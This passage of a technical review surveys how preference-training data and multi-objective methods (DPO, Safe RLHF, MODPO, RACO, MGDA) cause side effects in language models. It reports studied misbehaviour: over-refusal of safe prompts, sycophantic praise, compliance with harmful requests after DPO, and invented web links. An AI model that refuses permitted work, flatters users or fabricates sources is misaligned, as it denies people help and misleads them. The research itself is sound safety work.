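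Memory is a serious alternative explanation. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the incident, OpenAI noted that memory can increase sycophancy, though not consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect without any training. Placing a one-paragraph user profile before a message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

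## Side effects traced to pairs in public preference datasets

Most of the experiments so far start with one objective and test how it affects another. Researchers can also start with a dataset that developers use, look for unintended behaviour in models trained on it, and then search for the pairs that caused it. They can see which responses the labels favour by examining the data, but to show that particular pairs cause a behaviour, they must change those pairs and train again.

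### What the labels reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder breaks the difference down into 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads pairs where a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The team keeps a description only if it matches the feature's activity on other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

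They applied this method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features that bear on safety and honesty. PRISM contains conversations about contentious topics with people from varied backgrounds.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, points | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
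| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |

HH-RLHF's annotators preferred cautious responses to harmful requests but marked down responses that expressed uncertainty about facts. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and note that earlier research found HH-RLHF training makes models overconfident. The labels suggest that helpfulness data may reduce hedging at least as strongly as refusal data increases it, making models less honest. Much of the concern about hedging has instead been that refusal data will make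 models too hesitant.

The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena is against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was most active, refusals of toxic requests lost to responses that often contained unsafe content. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different method in *Feedback Forensics*. They had a language model judge which response in each Arena pair showed a given trait more, then compared its judgments with the human votes. Voters tended to reject responses that refused or admitted uncertainty, and to choose those that were more confident or more factually correct. Findeis and colleagues trained no models on the votes, so their results are correlations.

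These preferences matter when developers mix datasets. Combining HH-RLHF with Arena data introduces direct disagreement about how to handle harmful requests, which HH-RLHF's own two halves don't have. Suppose that refusals of such requests win 80% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 20% in Arena. (These figures are invented.) With equal numbers of pairs from each, refusals win half of all comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns no preference either way. With three Arena pairs for every HH-RLHF pair, refusals win 35%, and the fitted reward difference is

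$$r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{comply}} = \log\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx -0.62$$

The combined model favours compliance, although one of its source datasets was collected partly to prevent it. A real network might avoid this by learning to detect which dataset a prompt resembles, but its behaviour would then depend on how the user phrased the request.

To test whether the Arena labels affect a trained model, Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on them. In safety comparisons, it picked the best response 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was most active. Retraining on the changed labels raised safety accuracy to 46.2%, while performance on other skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed about the same.

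Because the team retrained the model, the result is good evidence that the labels on those pairs caused much of the safety failure. The repaired model still fails more than half of the safety comparisons, and the mathematics tests don't measure whether it now prefers refusals on harmless requests too. It is also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained with it would behave.

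The method can also find preferences that are reasonable in the dataset but could cause problems elsewhere. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, because the annotators mostly lean to the centre or left politically. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in general, even when a user needs to hear about it.

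### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a side effect from a policy's behaviour back to its training pairs. They compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 just before and just after DPO on 378,000 pairs. DPO made the model comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when the request came with an instruction about how to write or format the answer. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after DPO. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

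Their method looks for training pairs that push the model's activations in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

1. They collected 150 prompts of this kind that the model refused before DPO and answered after it.
2. They ran both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and averaged its internal activations over each response. Subtracting the refusal's average from the compliant response's average gave a difference for each prompt, and the mean of the 150 differences gave a behaviour vector, $v$.
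3. They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's. This gave one vector, $d$, for each pair.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(v,d) = \frac{v \cdot d}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}$$

5. They altered the highest-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the same starting model, and measured how often the new model complied.

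The ranking resembles the earlier inner product between the gradients of two pairs, but it uses activations, which take much less compute than gradients. Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. Xiao and Aranguri tested three ways of changing the data, using 120 prompts from real conversations that they had not used to build the behaviour vector.

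| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

These are relative reductions, so removing the 30,000 pairs left more than a third of the harmful responses. Those pairs made up only 8% of the data, and removing them caused no loss in mathematics, instruction following or performance on XSTest's safe prompts. The ranked removals worked much better than a control that removed random pairs, so simply having less DPO data can't explain the improvement. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that particular preference pairs interfere with a policy's safety.

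Swapping labels removes a push towards compliance and adds a push towards refusal, so it could make a model safer even if the pairs had done little harm. Its larger effect therefore doesn't mean that more of the original problem came from those pairs. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's mathematics score. Dropping four source models changes the data in another way, and fits Blank and colleagues' finding that the models that write the responses can matter a great deal.

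Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the pairs were mislabelled, but whether they were depends on the labelling objective. Some of the highest-ranked prompts asked for crude comedy, and one asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A labeller judging how well a response follows instructions could reasonably prefer the poem, while one judging harmlessness might prefer the refusal. At the other end of the ranking, one chosen response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which looks like over-refusal. The dataset therefore encouraged compliance on some prompts and excessive caution on others.

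This mixture also limits what a ranking can explain by itself. Any behaviour will have a highest-ranked and a lowest-ranked pair, and some of the OLMo 2 pairs trained the model to refuse, so the ranking doesn't show why the model became more compliant overall. Retraining without the highest-ranked pairs shows that they contributed, but it doesn't explain why the opposing pairs failed to prevent the change.

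### Auditing a dataset before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find side effects before they happened. They audited Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference data that Blank and colleagues had studied for sycophancy. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and grouped its features into clusters, each representing a concept such as refusal or a formatting style. These features describe how the model to be trained represents the text, whereas Movva and colleagues' features describe differences in the text itself.

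For each pair $i$ and concept $m$, the team calculated $u_{i,m}$, which is positive when the concept appears more in the chosen response and negative when it appears more in the rejected one. They then compared its average within a group of similar pairs, $B$, with its average over the rest of the dataset:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer, and longer responses are more likely to contain many concepts. A large positive $\Delta$ means the labels favour the concept more in that group than elsewhere, so the model may learn to express it there.

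To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's responses before and after DPO. Predictions from the dataset-wide analysis matched the actual changes in concepts with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, the $R^2$ was only 0.58. Many of those prompt groups made up about 0.1% of the data, so they had little chance to change the model. The method is thus worse at predicting side effects confined to unusual prompts, which are the ones developers are most likely to miss. The test prompts also came from Dolci itself, so neither figure measures how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

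Goodfire, the company that carried out the audit, has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the 0.9 figure and includes an invitation to sign up for Silico, the product Goodfire is building around these techniques. The paper describes the failures more openly.

#### Weaker refusals

The audit predicted that Dolci would weaken refusals, because in some of its pairs the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Tülu 3's preference data for the largest. After DPO, all four refused fewer harmful requests, fewer benign requests and fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. The models seem to have become more compliant in general rather than lost specific safety knowledge, which makes them more helpful on some prompts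 and more dangerous on others.

The result helps explain why safety scores fell during DPO in *Tulu 3*, where no run isolated the cause. Bhalla and colleagues retrained their models with several changes meant to protect refusals. Removing suspect pairs helped in some cases, but reward shaping worked most consistently. This method adds to or subtracts from a response's reward according to how strongly the response expresses a chosen concept. It raised refusals of harmful requests without a similar rise in over-refusal, and kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. This supports the claim that the learning signal in the pairs weakened refusals. However, shaping can also strengthen refusal beyond anything in the original data, so its success doesn't measure how much of the loss the suspect pairs caused.

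Ai2 (2026), the nonprofit that built Dolci and the OLMo models, also accepts that preference training made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests and that Goodfire traced part of the change to specific pairs. Ai2 relies on Goodfire's experiments, so its account isn't an independent replication, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own data.

#### Invented links and praise for bad physics

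Other side effects appeared only on particular kinds of prompt. After DPO on Dolci, the Llama model gave many more web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. The researchers inspected the links and found that almost all were invented, so training for apparent helpfulness had damaged honesty. A list of links makes a response look well researched, and the labels seem to have favored that appearance whether or not the pages existed. Bai and colleagues saw the same failure to check in their crowdworkers.

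After DPO, the model also praised users who asked grand-sounding but meaningless questions about physics, which it had previously answered neutrally. Its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, partly because they were already high. A developer who ran only those tests would conclude that DPO had no effect on sycophancy, although Blank and colleagues' challenges to OLMo 3 had revealed a large increase. Each test can miss some kinds of sycophancy, so an unchanged average on one test is weak evidence that preference data are harmless.

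These effects were much harder to remove than the loss of refusals. The best intervention reduced the number of invented links by a statistically significant amount, but not to its level before DPO. Its effect on physics sycophancy was too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing the model before and after DPO shows that training on Dolci caused both problems, but it remains unproven that the flagged pairs caused the physics sycophancy.

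The audit also found a group of pairs that rewarded crude fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills nearby fish, a behaviour that nobody would think to test for. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised data. DPO may have amplified a habit that the model already had, in which case filtering only the preference pairs would not remove it.

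### Safety values in OLMo 3

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the same pipeline by measuring which values OLMo 3 prioritizes in its answers. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model at successive training stages with questions that implicitly set one value against another, such as safety against personal freedom, and ranked the values by how often each prevailed. Safety-related values rose during supervised training and fell during DPO. This agrees with Goodfire's audit, which used a different measure.

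They also predicted the changes during DPO without training a model. Using a method like Xiao and Aranguri's, they compared the activation differences between chosen and rejected responses with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the orders match exactly. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often. Many safety values tend to go with refusing, so a method that detected only the drop in refusals would appear to predict changes in dozens of values. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for researchers' ability to forecast subtle changes in a model's priorities.

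Sun and colleagues also ran DPO on a sample of 16,000 pairs with the labels reversed. Values associated with refusal rose, and the change was larger than the one produced by the same pairs with their original labels. The supervised model seems to have been easier to make more cautious than less cautious.

In another of their runs, DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs made OLMo 3 less safe. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but much less safe than OLMo 3's own. A modern model already handles many of these requests better than the 2022 models that supplied the responses, so raising the probability of an old chosen response can make it less safe even though every label is correct. This is a particular risk when developers reuse old public datasets, and they can't detect it by comparing chosen with rejected responses.

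### When filtering does no better than chance

The approach used in the OLMo 2 experiment may not work for every unwanted behaviour. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours by finding and removing the training examples behind them, and mostly failed. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 25,000 supervised examples and ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour. Their ranking methods included a language-model judge, probes trained on the model's activations, an activation method inspired by Goodfire's and a compute-intensive gradient method. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of random examples.

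For most behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an argument or using bold text, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. One case especially relevant to supportive-tone training is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to it, but removing 10% of the data by any of the methods did not make the model say it less.

The ranking methods themselves were of some use. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice also makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, so the team knew which examples to look for. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

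| How they chose examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The methods worked when the behaviour had one identifiable source. Rosser and Lee think the other behaviours were hard to filter because the model had largely learned them before supervised training, as parts of a general assistant persona. Training on almost any assistant-like data could then bring them out together. As evidence, they found that training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, although these have little to do with political views or presenting both sides.

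Refusal was the main exception. Targeted filtering reduced it. Training on coding problems alone did not increase it, but adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought it back. Xiao and Aranguri's experiment also concerned refusal, so the conflict with their result is smaller than it first appears. A model may learn when to refuse from fairly few examples but need many to learn its tone and style.

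The failure is also hard to extend to preference data because the two experiments differ. Rosser and Lee used single supervised responses, a LoRA adapter and a 1% sample of the full dataset, and started from a model that was not yet a reliable assistant. Xiao and Aranguri started from a trained assistant and used preference pairs, whose rejected responses give the model an explicit contrast to learn from. Removing a pair removes that contrast, whereas removing one supervised response may leave thousands of others in the same general style.

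Filtering doesn't always work in preference training, however, as Blank and colleagues found with sycophancy. It looks most promising for changes in refusal and least promising for diffuse habits such as deference and warmth. To fix those, developers may have to change how they generate the responses.

It is unclear how much these side effects matter for the largest commercial models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties in its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised training together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. If the finding holds more widely, preference pairs may account for less of a commercial model's safety behaviour than of OLMo's.

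## Losses and gradient rules for several objectives

Developers can also try to reduce interference by changing how training combines the objectives, without removing or relabelling preference pairs. Some methods change the loss, and others change how the update uses each objective's gradient. Papers report better trade-offs for almost every method, but many of the gains over a plain weighted loss are small or depend on weak baselines.

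### Weighted losses

The baseline gives each objective a fixed weight and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{help}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{harm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}, \qquad w_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{harm}} = 1$$

This needs no extra models, and training several policies with different weights produces a trade-off curve.

Weighting losses and weighting rewards can favour opposite responses. Suppose helpfulness labels favour a full answer over a refusal 80% of the time, and harmlessness labels favour the refusal 99% of the time. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a weighted DPO loss fits the average label, which favours the full answer 56% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 1%). Bradley–Terry reward models would give the full answer a lead of 1.39 on helpfulness and the refusal a lead of 4.60 on harmlessness. The weighted reward difference is then 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 ×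 4.60 = −0.41, which favours the refusal because combining rewards gives near-unanimous labels more influence.

### Harm as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (2023) combines rewards, but the developer sets a limit on harm instead of a weight. The method trains a reward model $r$ on helpfulness labels and a cost model $c$ on harmlessness labels, which also mark each response as safe or unsafe. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss as

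$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale. The last two terms fix this by pushing unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so a limit on the cost has a clear meaning.

Policy training then maximises the helpfulness reward, with the usual penalty for drift, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $d$. To enforce the limit, training uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm. Leaving out the drift penalty, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

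$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, the second update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the policy's average cost relative to the limit. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the cost is 0.5 too high, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.05. It falls again once the cost drops below the limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the policy loss by $1+\lambda$, so harmlessness gets a share of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and helpfulness gets the rest.

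Safe RLHF is therefore optimising a weighted sum at any given moment, which can keep it from settling on the right policy when the Pareto front has a dent. In the earlier example with models X, Y and Z, a harmlessness limit of 55 should select Y. But when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1, X and Z tie for the best combined score and Y scores lower. Training could therefore keep $\lambda$ near 1 while the policy moves back and forth between X and Z.

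A limit on the average cost also permits some very harmful responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stricter constraints. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

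Training may not satisfy the constraint. Lu and Jiang tested a Lagrangian method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, requiring a conciseness score of at least 0.85. The model followed instructions better than models trained with the other methods they tested, but its conciseness score was 0.58.

### Adding the other objectives to the DPO loss

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, which optimises a weighted sum of rewards without reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has helpfulness pairs and a trained harmlessness reward model. By the same reasoning as in DPO, the best policy for the weighted reward satisfies

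$$\beta h = w_{\text{help}}\,\Delta r_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta r_{\text{harm}}$$

for every pair. Here $h$ is the chosen response's log ratio minus the rejected one's, and $\Delta r$ is the corresponding difference in reward. Solving for $\Delta r_{\text{help}}$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta h - w_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta r_{\text{harm}}}{w_{\text{help}}}\right)\right]$$

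The extra term changes how strongly the loss pushes the policy to favour the chosen response. If the more helpful response is also more harmful, $\Delta r_{\text{harm}}$ is negative, which lowers the loss and weakens the push towards that response. If one response is better on both objectives, the push towards it is stronger.

The paper describes MODPO as theoretically equivalent to reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. This equivalence depends on the same assumptions as DPO's. If the harmlessness reward model scores refusals above answers even on harmless questions, MODPO passes that error on to the policy. The experiments covered at most three objectives and didn't include mathematics or multi-turn conversations.

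Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, use a similar loss to protect earlier objectives when training in stages. Their method, SPO, begins with ordinary DPO on the first objective, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. In theory, the second stage maximises the reward for the new objective while keeping the first objective's reward above a threshold. The loss is

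$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_2 - \alpha\beta h_1)\big]$$

where $h_1$ measures how far the first stage moved the model towards the chosen response, and $h_2$ does the same for the stage in progress. The first stage supplies its own implicit reward, so SPO needs no separate reward model. A pair that agrees with the first objective gets more weight, and one that contradicts it gets less. Later stages add a term for each earlier one. In practice, $\alpha$ is usually a fixed number, so nothing guarantees that the first objective stays above its threshold. Lou and colleagues suggest adjusting $\alpha$ during training to solve this problem.

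The SPO experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs altered to create more conflict, for example with harmless but unhelpful refusals. The models learned helpfulness first and harmlessness second. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers.

| SPO compared with | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 13B | Harmlessness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
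| Safe RLHF | 64.9% | 55.8% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| DPO on mixed pairs | 77.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Sequential DPO | 78.0% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |

SPO beat sequential DPO on both objectives at 13 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it was more helpful and less harmless, so it was not clearly better at that size. After one epoch of harmlessness training, the sequential DPO model refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions, while the SPO model refused none. Much of the sequential DPO model's over-refusal probably comes from the refusals that Lou and colleagues added to the data.

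They also varied $\alpha$ to trace a trade-off curve. With $\alpha$ at 0, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness reward was 1.42 and its harmlessness reward was 2.29. These became 6.53 and 1.30 with $\alpha$ at 0.05, and 7.13 and −1.42 with $\alpha$ at 0.7. About 90% of the gain in helpfulness therefore came from the first small increase. This is hard to explain from the loss, because with $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 multiplies $h_1$ by only 0.005, so even an $h_1$ of 20 shifts the expression inside $\sigma$ by just 0.1. The experiment is worth repeating with several random seeds.

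### Combining gradients

Gradient rules keep a separate loss for each objective and reweight the losses at every step. Let $g_i$ be the direction that improves objective $i$ fastest. A small step in direction $d$ improves that objective if $\langle g_i, d\rangle$ is positive.

Suppose two objectives have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Their average is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, whose inner product is −0.5 with $g_1$ and 1.5 with $g_2$. A step along the average therefore harms the first objective and improves the second.

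The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest weighted average, known as the minimum-norm combination:

$$\min_{c_1, c_2 \ge 0} \|c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2\| \quad \text{with } c_1 + c_2 = 1$$

When the two directions conflict, the first weight is

$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - \langle g_1, g_2\rangle}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{5 + 2}{10} = 0.7$$

The second weight is 0.3, which gives $0.7\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(-2,1) = (0.1, 0.3)$. The inner product with both $g_1$ and $g_2$ is 0.1, so both objectives improve. The second objective improves more slowly than before, because its inner product falls from 1.5 to 0.1. If no direction improves both objectives, the shortest combination is zero and MGDA stops.

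MGDA computes the weights from the gradients alone, so a developer can't make harmlessness count more than helpfulness. It also gives short gradients too much weight. If one objective is nearly solved and its gradient is close to zero, MGDA puts almost all the weight on that objective, and training can stall while the other is still far from solved.

### RACO

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that lets the developer set a weight for each objective and then corrects the weighted gradient. RACO adapts an earlier algorithm called CAGrad.

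1. Compute each objective's DPO gradient $g_i$ and the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, using the developer's weights.
2. Find nonnegative weights $p_i$, adding up to 1, that minimise $\langle G, g_0\rangle + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G\|$, where $G = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This favours objectives that $g_0$ serves badly. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the correction.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that is larger than $w_i$ to $w_i$. This "clipping" keeps the correction from leaning too heavily towards an objective that the developer gave little weight.
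4. Recompute $G$ with the clipped weights, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and update the model with the result.

In the worked example with equal weights, $g_0$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and RACO's correction points entirely towards the first objective. With $c = 0.4$, which Chen and colleagues used for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the corrected direction is about $(-0.22, 0.5)$, which still harms the first objective, but less than half as much as $g_0$ does. With $c = 0.8$, which they used for base models, the direction is about $(0.07, 0.5)$, and both objectives improve.

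Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, RACO settles only at critical points of the weighted loss, where the loss's gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent on a weighted loss also does this, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO reaches better trade-offs. Any advantage would have to come from reaching a better critical point or reaching one sooner.

The evidence for this advantage comes from trade-off curves. Chen and colleagues trained each model with five weights, from 0.2 to 0.8, and compared RACO with a weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. Their first task was summarising Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. RACO had the best curve for both Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but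 only RACO also made them more concise.

The RACO paper tests helpfulness and harmlessness on the BeaverTails dataset, using base and instruction-tuned versions of two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It reports better trade-offs for RACO in all four models. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained with RACO were sometimes slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

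### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, try to correct MGDA's bias toward short gradients. Their rule divides each objective's gradient by its current loss, finds the minimum-norm weights for these scaled gradients, and then applies those weights to the original gradients. This gives more weight to an objective with a high loss and a small gradient, which is probably far from solved.

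The first test of MGDA-Decoupled was a two-dimensional problem in which both objectives share the same best solution. It reached that solution in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, while ordinary MGDA stalled. Because one solution is best for both objectives, the test measures speed but not how well a method handles a trade-off.

Applying the weights to the original gradients also removes MGDA's guarantee that both objectives improve. In the worked example, if the second objective's loss is twice the first's, the weights become about 0.53 and 0.47, and the combined direction, $(-0.41, 0.47)$, harms the first objective. All DPO losses start at $\log 2$, so the rule initially matches MGDA, but the problem can appear once the losses differ. Vári-Kakas and colleagues also use the Adam optimiser, which can change the update's direction again.

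They trained Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The table shows the win percentage minus the loss percentage. GroupDRO gives more weight to objectives with higher training losses.

| Training | Gemma, overall | Gemma, honesty | Qwen, overall | Qwen, honesty |
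|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 5.1 | −64.1 | −45.2 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −44.5 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | 6.3 | −60.9 | −44.2 |
| MGDA, gradients scaled to equal length | 14.4 | 5.1 | −60.1 | −42.6 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | 5.6 | −59.4 | −43.7 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives in both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested each method's improvement only against the untrained model, so the differences from equal weights could be due to chance. They also trained each method at a single setting, so there are no trade-off curves to compare. They expect larger gains for helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict more than UltraFeedback's objectives, but they didn't test harmlessness.

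### Whether the gradients conflict

These rules are most useful when gradients point in opposing directions. If two gradients are at right angles, any combination with positive weights improves both objectives to first order, and MGDA only shifts weight towards the shorter gradient. Bhandari and colleagues measured angles very close to 90° in sequential DPO, which casts doubt on the premise that the gradients conflict.

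Simultaneous training should, in theory, produce more conflict. In sequential training, the first objective's gradient may already be small when the second stage begins, so its measured direction could be mostly noise. In simultaneous training with two objectives, a weighted loss reaches a critical point only when

$$w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0$$

At the best trade-off, the two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Conflict should therefore become stronger as a model approaches that point, but a short training run may end long before then.

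Lu and Jiang measured gradients during simultaneous reinforcement learning for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on mathematics problems. In all three models they examined, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive, and moved towards zero as training continued. The objectives clearly interfered even without strong gradient conflict, and accuracy often fell. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained for all three objectives with equal weights.

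MGDA made the problem worse in that model, where accuracy fell 42 points from its peak with MGDA and 14 with equal weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described earlier, only equal weights interfered with accuracy, which fell 20 points from its peak. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 31% to 80% in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

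Lu and Jiang's objectives may not behave like helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored clarity by features such as numbered steps and, in another task, helpfulness by word count. They also tried PKU-SafeRLHF, but the model already scored 0.999 on harmlessness before training because the classifier detected toxic language, not unsafe advice.

Some preference datasets contain direct conflict. In 60% of the Reddit examples that Chen and colleagues used, the better summary was also the longer one, so the quality and conciseness labels are opposite. The DPO gradients for such a pair point in opposite directions. A gradient rule suits this kind of data, but the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF almost never overlap. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Vári-Kakas and colleagues include measured gradient angles in their main results, so it is unclear how much conflict their methods resolved.

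Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, tracks the covariance between each objective's reward and the signal that drives the policy update, and raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. It doesn't use separate gradients for each objective. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best target raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, but lowered the conciseness score from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER didn't prevent a severe loss of content in a summarisation task.

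### Tuning, baselines and judges

A new method can look better because the baselines are weak. For their mixed DPO baseline, Lou and colleagues picked the winner at random when both responses in a pair were harmless, which threw away useful helpfulness labels. The safety-first DPO baseline described earlier keeps those labels and would have been stronger. Lou and colleagues also ran Safe RLHF with its default settings. Baselines can also be mislabeled. The results that *MetaAligner* (2024) reports for "MODPO" come from a different algorithm, Controllable DPO.

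Tuning can also give one method an advantage. Chen and colleagues chose $c$ for each kind of model, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. A fair comparison would give the weighted loss as many trial runs, for example to tune its learning rate and $\beta$. Lu and Jiang did one useful check of this kind in their instruction-following experiment, where they also trained with COVER's average weights held fixed. The fixed weights scored 0.68 for instruction-following, compared with 0.71 for COVER. The gap is about twice the standard deviation between runs, which is some evidence that changing the weights during training helps, although each score averages only three runs.

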